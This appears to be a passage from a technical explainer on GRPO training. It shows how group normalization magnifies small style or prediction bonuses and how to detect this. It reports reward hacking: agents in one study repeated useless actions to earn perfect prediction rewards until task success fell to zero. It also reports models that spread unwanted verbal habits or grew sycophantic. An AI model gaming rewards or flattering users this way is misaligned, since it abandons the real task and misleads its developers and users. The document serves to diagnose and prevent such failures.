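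A large bonus can also cause the opposite error, making the filter discard a group that contains both right and wrong answers. This happens, for example, when every answer in the group is either correct and long or wrong and short, and both kinds earn 1, so the total reward doesn't vary.

Common implementations differ on this point:

- In verl, the user chooses the quantity. The filter discards groups whose responses all have the same value of a setting called "metric", which can be "acc", "score", "seq_reward" or "seq_final_reward". The example uses "acc", the accuracy.
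- NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter that keeps any group whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero. Its example configuration also switches on a length penalty. If the penalty enters the reward before the code measures the spread, correct answers that differ only in length pass the filter.
- swift, another training library, likewise skips groups with zero standard deviation in reward.
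- Zeng (2025), in *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO)*, documentation for the AReaL library, describes the exclusion of groups that are uniformly correct or incorrect, as in the original method.

These filters keep different groups only when the reward has a second term besides correctness, which may be why the difference gets little attention. The GDPO mathematics runs had two terms and filtered on "seq_reward", whose name suggests the response's total reward. If so, all-correct groups with some long answers stayed in the training data. Those groups probably helped push the model toward short answers, and filtering on accuracy instead might have left more answers over the length limit.

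For a graded task reward, such as the share of test cases passed, exact ties may be rare. A filter then needs a minimum spread in the task reward, because a difference of 0.001 would otherwise be enough to keep a group.

### The cost of discarded groups

The more groups tie, the more text the model has to generate for each group it trains on. On the mathematics problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, 44 percent of groups of eight attempts were tied, as were 32 percent of groups of 16. To fill a batch with untied groups, the model therefore has to generate about 1.8 times as many groups as the batch holds with groups of eight, or about 1.5 times as many with groups of 16. For 11 percent of the problems, the model got all 64 recorded attempts right or all 64 wrong, so larger groups would rarely break ties on those problems.

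Filtering requires more generation as the model learns. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, it needed 3.5 times as many groups as it kept, although it also improved the hardest problems fastest. In the PAPO study's GRPO run, the share of samples with zero advantage reached 69 percent, at which point filtering would require generating about 3.2 times as many groups as it kept. The example settings in verl generate responses to 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512 prompts, and training stops with an error if ten rounds don't fill it.

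*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because when the system waits for all responses to finish, the longest ones take up most of the generation time. Its filtered run also reached the same accuracy sooner than the unfiltered one. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, accuracy peaked around step 75, and afterwards the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it and used more compute. The paper's explanation is doubtful because it describes the filter as removing correct responses from within a prompt's group, whereas *DAPO* discards whole groups.

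*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter narrows training to questions of medium difficulty. If the model solves a question 2 percent of the time, a group of 16 answers will be all wrong in 72 percent of cases, so the filter usually drops it. Plain GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards learns nothing from those groups either, but the filter replaces them with easier questions. *Reinforce-Ada* instead draws more samples for hard questions, which makes a group with both right and wrong answers more likely.

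Filtering also discards groups where a style preference may be harmless. For example, a designer who wants shorter answers to easy questions can no longer teach this directly on questions the model always gets right. Removing one kind of tied group may also not be enough. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, skipping all-fail groups only partly rescued training.

### Learning from saturated groups

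Several 2026 papers describe attempts to use all-correct groups instead of discarding them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this on 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model answered correctly in all eight attempts. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Change to GRPO | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
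| None | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions in each group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Reward model's score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Judge's score for reasoning added | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Judge's score for diversity added | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Two rewards of zero added to the calculation | 29.2 | 32.9 |

Normalization magnifies the three added scores just as it does a style bonus in a tied group. The reward model's score helped both models, the reasoning score helped only the smaller one, and the diversity score hurt both. Whether a magnified score does harm therefore depends on what it measures, and there is no clear reason to expect that rewarding correct tags would help a model reason.

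The best method has the model itself write two wrong solutions, which restores a real contrast in correctness. Wrong answers made by changing only the last line of a correct solution did not work and left the 4B model at 33.4. When only 40 percent of the training problems were saturated, the full method still raised the average from 38.0 to 39.8.

The added wrong solutions should also keep the bonus's effective weight closer to λ, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. With two wrong answers in a group of eight, the standard deviation is at least about 0.4, so a 0.05 bonus has an effective weight of about 0.12 instead of 2. A designer would have to check that the deliberately wrong solutions have tags as often as the correct ones. Otherwise, the model would learn to use tags from the full reward difference between right and wrong answers.

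Adding two zeros to the reward calculation gives nearly the same effective weight, because the zeros also widen the spread. But they give every correct response a positive advantage without adding information about which solution is better, and the 4B model ended up well below plain GRPO.

### A floor or a larger stabilizer

A designer can instead keep tied groups and put a floor f under the standard deviation used in the division. When a tied group's standard deviation is below f, the normalization divides by f, and the tags have an effective weight of λ/f. To keep the effective weight of a 0.05 bonus at 0.10, the floor has to be 0.5.

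Raising the stabilizer ε has a similar but less selective effect, because ε is added to every group's standard deviation. The table compares a half-correct group with an all-correct group in which half the responses have tags.

| Setting | Weight of tags, all correct | Weight of a correct answer, half correct | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.000001 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| ε = 0.0001 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
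| ε = 0.025 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 0.24 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Floor of 0.33 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| Floor of 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.05 |

The first value is the default in the framework that *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* used. Even an ε of 0.0001 would have to be 250 times larger to halve the weight of the tags, and about 5,000 times larger to bring that weight near 0.10. An ε that large also halves the weight of a correct answer, so the tags still count for a tenth as much as correctness instead of a twentieth.

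A floor of 0.33 hardly changes mixed groups of eight, because their standard deviation is almost never lower than that, so it keeps the extra weight that group normalization gives to hard questions. A floor of 0.5 removes nearly all of that extra weight, since the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards never exceeds 0.5, and the advantage becomes about twice the mean-only advantage. Either floor also limits noise. For the earlier judge that rates equally good answers 0.80 or 0.81, a floor of 0.5 and λ = 0.05 reduce the gap between the advantages from 2 to 0.001.

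### A cap on the bonus's advantage

Gwak and Ritter found, with an adjustment capped at 0.05, that limiting the reward does not limit the advantage, so a cap has to come after normalization. The code can calculate each response's advantage with and without the bonus and limit the difference to, say, 0.05 in either direction. In a tied group with half the responses tagged, this changes the advantages from +1 and −1 to +0.05 and −0.05.

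Simple clipping goes wrong in lopsided groups. If one of eight correct responses has tags, clipping changes the advantages from +2.65 and −0.38 to +0.05 and −0.05. They no longer add up to zero, and the update slightly lowers the probability of the group's responses overall. Shrinking all eight advantages by the same factor keeps their sum at zero, with +0.05 for the tagged response and −0.007 for each of the others.

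### Withdrawing the bonus once the model has learned the format

A format bonus has served its purpose once nearly every response has the tags. If one response in an all-correct group of eight then lacks them, it still gets an advantage of −2.65, so there is a case for removing the bonus altogether.

The designer should set λ to zero in one step. Lowering it gradually changes little in tied groups, because normalization cancels λ until it is close in size to the stabilizer. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, one run collapsed even though its coefficient was shrinking, and withdrawing the bonus worked only when it was done early.

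Once the bonus is gone, whether the model keeps using the tags depends on the rest of the training. If the parser needs the tags to find the answer, the task reward will maintain them. If the designer merely prefers them, the penalty for drifting from the starting model may even push the model back toward its original format. A length bonus has no comparable stopping point, because answers can always get shorter, so the designer has to choose a target length and withdraw the bonus when the model reaches it.

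## Checking whether a bonus has taken over a training run

Total reward doesn't reliably show whether a small bonus has taken over, because it can rise while the model gets worse at its task, as it did with Verma's search agent. In such cases, he first examines the reward's components separately and audits the model's behaviour. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a preprint from July 2026, reports the most direct controlled test of what can go wrong.

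### A tiny reward for predicting the next observation

Yu Wang, an independent researcher, carried out 74 training runs, nearly all with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The small reward in this study was for predicting what the agent would observe after its next action, not for style. Like a tag bonus, it was added to a much larger task reward and went through group normalization.

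Most runs used ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, in which an attempt can last 50 steps. Success earned 10, failure earned 0, and each invalid action cost 0.1. At every step the model also predicted a few features of the next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with what happened and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The extra reward at step t was

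$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The model gained reward when its score rose from the previous step and lost reward when the score fell. Over an attempt, these changes added up to λ × (last score minus first score), so they could not total more than 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. Each update used eight tasks with four attempts at each, and a run lasted 150 updates.

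### How success fell to zero

The 4-billion-parameter model ended with a success rate of 49.5 percent when trained without the prediction reward and 1.0 percent when trained with it under group normalization.

The success rate peaked at 34.4 percent around update 25, began to fall around update 45 and reached zero at update 85. The 8-billion-parameter model followed a similar course and reached zero at update 65. The smallest model never improved much and reached zero at update 30. All three final models predicted every observation correctly but used all 50 steps of every attempt without succeeding.

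Wang replayed 12 attempts by a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model and 12 by a healthy one. The collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per attempt instead of 4.6, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time instead of 21 percent. An agent that keeps doing the same thing can easily predict what it will see next. Only 0.5 percent of the collapsed model's actions were invalid, compared with 17.3 percent for the healthy model, so a developer who tracked only valid actions and formatting would have preferred the collapsed one.

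The decline comes from all-wrong groups, in which every attempt at a task fails. When all four attempts fail, they earn the same task reward, and the division cancels λ just as it does for tags. The update then favours whichever steps improved the predictions. This moves the model toward familiar situations, where it succeeds less often, so more groups are all wrong and the prediction reward determines more of the next update. In a run with eight attempts per task, the share of all-wrong groups rose from a little over half to 100 percent as success fell to zero. In healthy runs, the share fell to about 25 percent.

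### Why the advantages reached 7 or more

Wang repeated the 4-billion-parameter run with smaller values of the bonus weight λ, and varying it tenfold made no visible difference. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, advantages in all-wrong groups reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, and final success was 1.0, 0.0 and 1.0 percent.

No advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73, or 1.5 if the sample standard deviation is used. But this code pooled the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values in total, which raises the limit to about 14.

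Suppose the prediction score rises by 1 at two of the 200 steps, falls by 1 at two others and stays the same at the rest. With λ at 0.1, the rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.014, so those four steps get advantages of about ±7.1. With λ at 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.0014 and the advantages are the same. The same four changes would get smaller advantages in a pool with fewer steps.

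Pooling is also why the cap of 0.1 per attempt gave no protection. The cap applies to the sum of the changes, but the code normalized each change separately. Designers who train agents therefore need to know which values the code pools before calculating how large a bonus can become.

The test of weights is less clear because the penalty for invalid actions also varied within all-wrong groups, and advantages that came mainly from that penalty wouldn't depend on λ either. But runs without the prediction reward had the same penalty and normalization and didn't collapse, so the penalty alone cannot have caused the collapse.

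### Changes that prevented the collapse

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The first column of numbers is the average of the last six checks during training, each on 32 games. Wang later tested some of the final models on 140 games.

| Run | Success in training | Success on 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward, group normalization | 49.5% | 42.9% |
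| Prediction reward, group normalization | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, mean-only advantage | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, mean-only advantage | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-wrong groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, per-component normalization | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Random noise in place of the prediction reward | 23.4% | |
| Prediction reward withdrawn early | 40.1% | |
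| Prediction reward withdrawn slowly | 0.0% | |

The first four rows are the best evidence in the study. Adding the prediction reward lowered success by 48.5 points with the division, but by only 1.0 point without it, which is well within the noise. The division alone did not cause this damage either.

Dropping all-wrong groups also prevented the collapse. It removed 23 to 77 percent of the samples from each update, which may explain why success stayed below the baseline during training. Some pressure from the prediction reward remained in groups with both successes and failures.

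Per-component normalization did worse, even though Wang limited the prediction reward's part of the advantage to λ. That part measured about 0.07, less than the 0.098 in the healthy mean-only run. He concludes that size alone does not decide the outcome, and blames the separate division for stretching small differences to a fixed size. But his comparison leaves out the task reward. If half the attempts succeed, the task reward has a standard deviation of 5 in the mean-only run, so 0.098 is about 2 percent of it. After separate normalization, the task reward has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.07 is 7 percent of that. The prediction reward may therefore have counted for more relative to success. A designer who applies λ after normalization needs to choose it for the normalized task reward rather than reuse a value chosen for the raw one.

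The noise run replaced the prediction scores with random scores of the same variance. Success fell sharply but never settled at zero. Magnified noise can evidently do harm on its own, as it did in the PAPO study's runs with random scores, but complete collapse seems to require a reward that the model can learn to raise.

A check for this problem is useful only if it comes early. When Wang reduced λ to zero during the early period of improvement, the model did not collapse. When he reduced it more slowly, the decline began around update 57, with λ still at 0.068, and the model did not recover during the roughly 30 final updates with λ below 0.01. He also took a model that had been at zero success for 70 updates and switched it to the mean-only advantage. The large advantages disappeared, but success was still zero at all 11 later checks. Because every attempt failed, the task reward gave the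 model nothing to learn from.

Other algorithms followed the same pattern. GiGPO, which adds finer groups of steps but still divides by a group's standard deviation, collapsed. PPO and RLOO did not collapse. RLOO subtracts the average of the other responses without dividing. REINFORCE++, which uses batch whitening, reached 48.4 percent with the prediction reward and 55.2 percent without it. With one run each, that gap is within the noise, so the result fairly directly supports the claim that a batch divisor keeps a small reward from taking over.

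### How far the result applies to style

The large differences are convincing. On ALFWorld, success fell to about zero in every run that kept both the prediction reward and an unmodified group division, whether a task had four, eight or sixteen attempts. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success fell to about 1 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the baseline and 59.4 percent for the mean-only run with the reward. Wang registered his predictions before the runs finished and reports the ones that failed. For instance, he expected the largest model to collapse last, but the middle one did.

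The smaller differences are much less certain. The work is a single-author preprint, and its comparisons use one family of models. The runs used about a quarter of the usual ALFWorld training budget, and most settings had only one random seed. Three seeds of the baseline scored 49.5, 39.1 and 51.6 percent in training, so the 39.6 percent from dropping all-wrong groups might not be a real loss. On 140 games the gap was only about 2 points.

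The prediction reward was also more dangerous than most style bonuses, because an agent can earn perfect prediction scores by repeating one useless action, which rules out success. A model that adds the right tags can still solve the problem. A length penalty is more like the prediction reward, because a model can satisfy it by giving up quickly, which would produce more all-wrong groups on hard questions. Wang's results therefore show that λ cancels in real training and that this can be disastrous, but not how much accuracy a model would lose to a 0.05 bonus for tags.

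### What to log during the run

The first quantity to log is the share of groups tied on the task reward, with all-correct and all-wrong groups counted separately. This calculation has to exclude the bonus, as does a filter for tied groups. As the model improves, the all-correct share should rise and the all-wrong share should fall. A rising all-wrong share was a sign of trouble in Wang's runs.

Average accuracy alone is not enough to work out the share of tied groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that about 65 percent of groups were tied, whereas a calculation that assigned every question the average success rate predicted 9 to 10 percent. Much of the difference could come from variation in question difficulty, and some from correlated mistakes by the grader.

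The share of tied groups also changes during a run. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), with eight responses per question on MATH, it rose from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.8 percent late. Shares are not comparable between runs with different group sizes, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) also points out. A question that the model solves one time in five produces a tied group 41 percent of the time with four responses, 17 percent with eight and 3 percent with sixteen.

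Some developers track near-zero advantages instead. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the share of advantages smaller than 0.01 grew from 14 to 48 percent while they trained an agent to operate phone apps. This share measures lost signal when tied groups have no other source of variation. With a tag bonus, tied groups get full-sized advantages and drop out of the count, so the share would fall as the bonus took over, which would look like an improvement.

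The second quantity is each component's share of the variance within a group. With t for the task reward and s for the style score, the share due to style is

$$\frac{\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(s) + \lambda\operatorname{Cov}(t,s)}{\operatorname{Var}(t+\lambda s)},$$

and the rest is due to the task. In a half-correct group where half of each kind of answer has tags, a bonus of 0.05 supplies 0.25 percent of the variance. In an all-correct group it supplies all of it. This measure also catches groups that are nearly tied. On WebShop the task score was continuous and exact ties did not form, so a count of ties would have missed the problem.

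How to combine the style shares of different groups depends on the normalization. Suppose 44 percent of groups are tied on correctness, the others are half correct, and half the responses in every group have tags. Averaging the style share over groups gives 44 percent, while adding up the variances before taking the share gives 0.4 percent. The average is the right figure for group normalization, because every group then has the same total of squared advantages. If the code only subtracts the mean, or divides by a batch-wide value, the right figure is 0.4 percent. If the code pools steps, the calculation should pool the same steps.

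Wang points out that his code could have tracked such a share, because the components entered the reward separately. He logged only their batch averages, so his runs don't show how early the measure would have given a warning.

The third quantity is how often responses earn the bonus, split by whether the answer is correct. It should be measured on a fixed set of prompts, because the questions a model still gets wrong become harder as training goes on. If tags become more common mainly among wrong answers, the model is probably collecting the bonus where it can't earn the task reward, and a conditioned bonus would remove that incentive. If they become more common equally among right and wrong answers, the model has learned to do this in general, which is harmless for tags but could be harmful for brevity. A conditioned bonus should produce an increase only among correct answers, but the same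 pattern can also mean that the parser fails to read untagged answers.

A combination of signs may work better than any one of them. Wang set an alarm to go off when the model's choices had become less varied, its predictions were at least 95 percent accurate and its attempts lasted at least 95 percent of the maximum length. On runs he had not used to set these thresholds, the alarm went off before all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 updates ahead, and gave one false alarm in 11 runs that did not collapse. Successful runs also lost variety, so that sign alone would have given false alarms. A similar alarm for style bonuses might go off when the bonus rate is near its ceiling and accuracy is flat or falling, but nobody appears to have tested one.

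### Changing the weight tenfold

If normalization is cancelling λ, cutting λ tenfold should change little. The quickest way to test this, which needs no training, is to recalculate the advantages for a saved batch of responses with λ at 0.05 and at 0.005, then compare the effective weight of the tags. In the batch described above, group normalization gives an average effective weight of 0.94 when λ is 0.05 and 0.89 when it is 0.005, a drop of 5 percent. If the advantage only subtracts the mean, the weight falls tenfold.

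A saved batch shows only what the next update would do. To see how the bonus affects learning, the designer needs short training runs, including one without the bonus.

| Bonus rate at λ = 0.005 compared with 0.05 | Bonus rate at λ = 0 compared with 0.05 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Much lower | Normalization, not λ, sets the strength of the bonus |
| About the same | About the same | The bonus has little effect at either weight |
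| Clearly lower | Lower still | λ works roughly as intended |

The run without a bonus matters because changing the weight of a bonus that has no effect also leaves the result unchanged. Two weights can also give the same result because both are strong enough to teach the style completely, as may have happened with the length weights in the GDPO paper. The designer should therefore compare how quickly the style spreads in the first few dozen updates, before its frequency reaches a ceiling.

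Two seeds at each weight are a sensible minimum. In Wang's runs, success reached zero at update 85 with four attempts per task, 135 with eight and 80 with sixteen, so the first two runs alone would have given the misleading impression that larger groups delay the collapse.

### A matched run without the division

The tenfold test can show that λ no longer has its intended effect, but not whether this is hurting the model. To check for harm, the designer can repeat the setups in the first four rows of Wang's table. This takes four training runs, with and without the bonus and, in each case, with and without dividing by the standard deviation, while everything else stays the same.

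The two runs without a bonus are necessary because the division also changes the size of the updates and how much weight easy and hard questions get. Comparing only the two runs with a bonus would mix those effects with the magnification of the bonus.

If the bonus lowers accuracy only when the code divides, normalization is the likely cause, and the designer can switch to a mean-only advantage or a batch divisor. If the bonus lowers accuracy by a similar amount in both pairs, the bonus itself is the problem, and the designer can reduce λ or make the bonus conditional on correctness. If accuracy holds in both pairs but the style spreads much faster with the division, the bonus is stronger than intended but has not yet done measurable damage. If removing the division changes accuracy equally with and without the bonus, that change is not evidence against the bonus.

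Without such a comparison, even a dramatic failure is hard to interpret. Wang also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate correct predictions through a separate loss term, with no prediction reward, and two of three seeds still fell to zero success. Normalizing a bonus can't have caused these failures, but on a chart of success rates they would look much the same as failures that it did cause.

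### Testing where the style costs accuracy

Standard benchmarks can miss the harm. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes had serious consequences, and the models agreed with false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. The experiment used fine-tuning, not a small bonus, but it shows that a test of tone should measure errors on high-stakes tasks and agreement with false beliefs.

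To test a style bonus, the designer can have the starting model answer the same questions with and without the style, then keep the questions where the style lowers accuracy. Some questions will make the list by chance, so the designer should confirm the drop on a separate sample of answers. The designer then measures accuracy and use of the style on these questions before and after training.

In the earlier example of a harmful style, accuracy fell by 4 points overall but by 20 on the hard prompts, so testing about 100 hard prompts would detect the change as reliably as testing 1,000 ordinary ones. If the model drops the style on hard prompts and keeps it elsewhere, it has learned when to use the style, and the bonus is doing little harm. If it uses the style everywhere and accuracy falls, the bonus has outweighed correctness, and comparing the matched runs can show whether the division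 is responsible.

Tags are easy to count, but tone is harder to measure because a phrase can be suitable in one answer and pointless in another. Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which a reader judges at least one use of it unnecessary or inappropriate. They also advise reporting response length, because longer answers have more room for any pattern to appear.

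### Style rewards that spread in deployed models

The clearest public case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company traced the habit to a reward for Nerdy, a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all "goblin" mentions in ChatGPT's responses.

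To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. Developers can use this method to find surface features that nobody meant to reward. Because the method compares responses to the same prompt, it measures the differences that GRPO also uses.

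OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the use of creature words grew by nearly the same proportion without it. Some generated text containing these words later became fine-tuning data, which could strengthen the habit further. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool. A designer who applies a style bonus to only some prompts should therefore track the style on the others too.

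Wu and colleagues describe an earlier case in which OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it made the model too eager to validate what users said. The change had not shown up in standard evaluations or signals of user preference.

Neither account traces the behaviour to reward normalization. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins attributes the habit to "particularly high rewards" for metaphors with creatures, which would be enough to spread it without any magnification. The explanation does not give the weight of the Nerdy reward or describe how the code calculated advantages. Users' complaints about other models' habits don't show whether normalization was involved either, because, as Wu and colleagues note, such complaints cannot isolate what happened in training. Normalization may have contributed to some of these habits, but finding out would require the developers' reward logs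 or matched runs.
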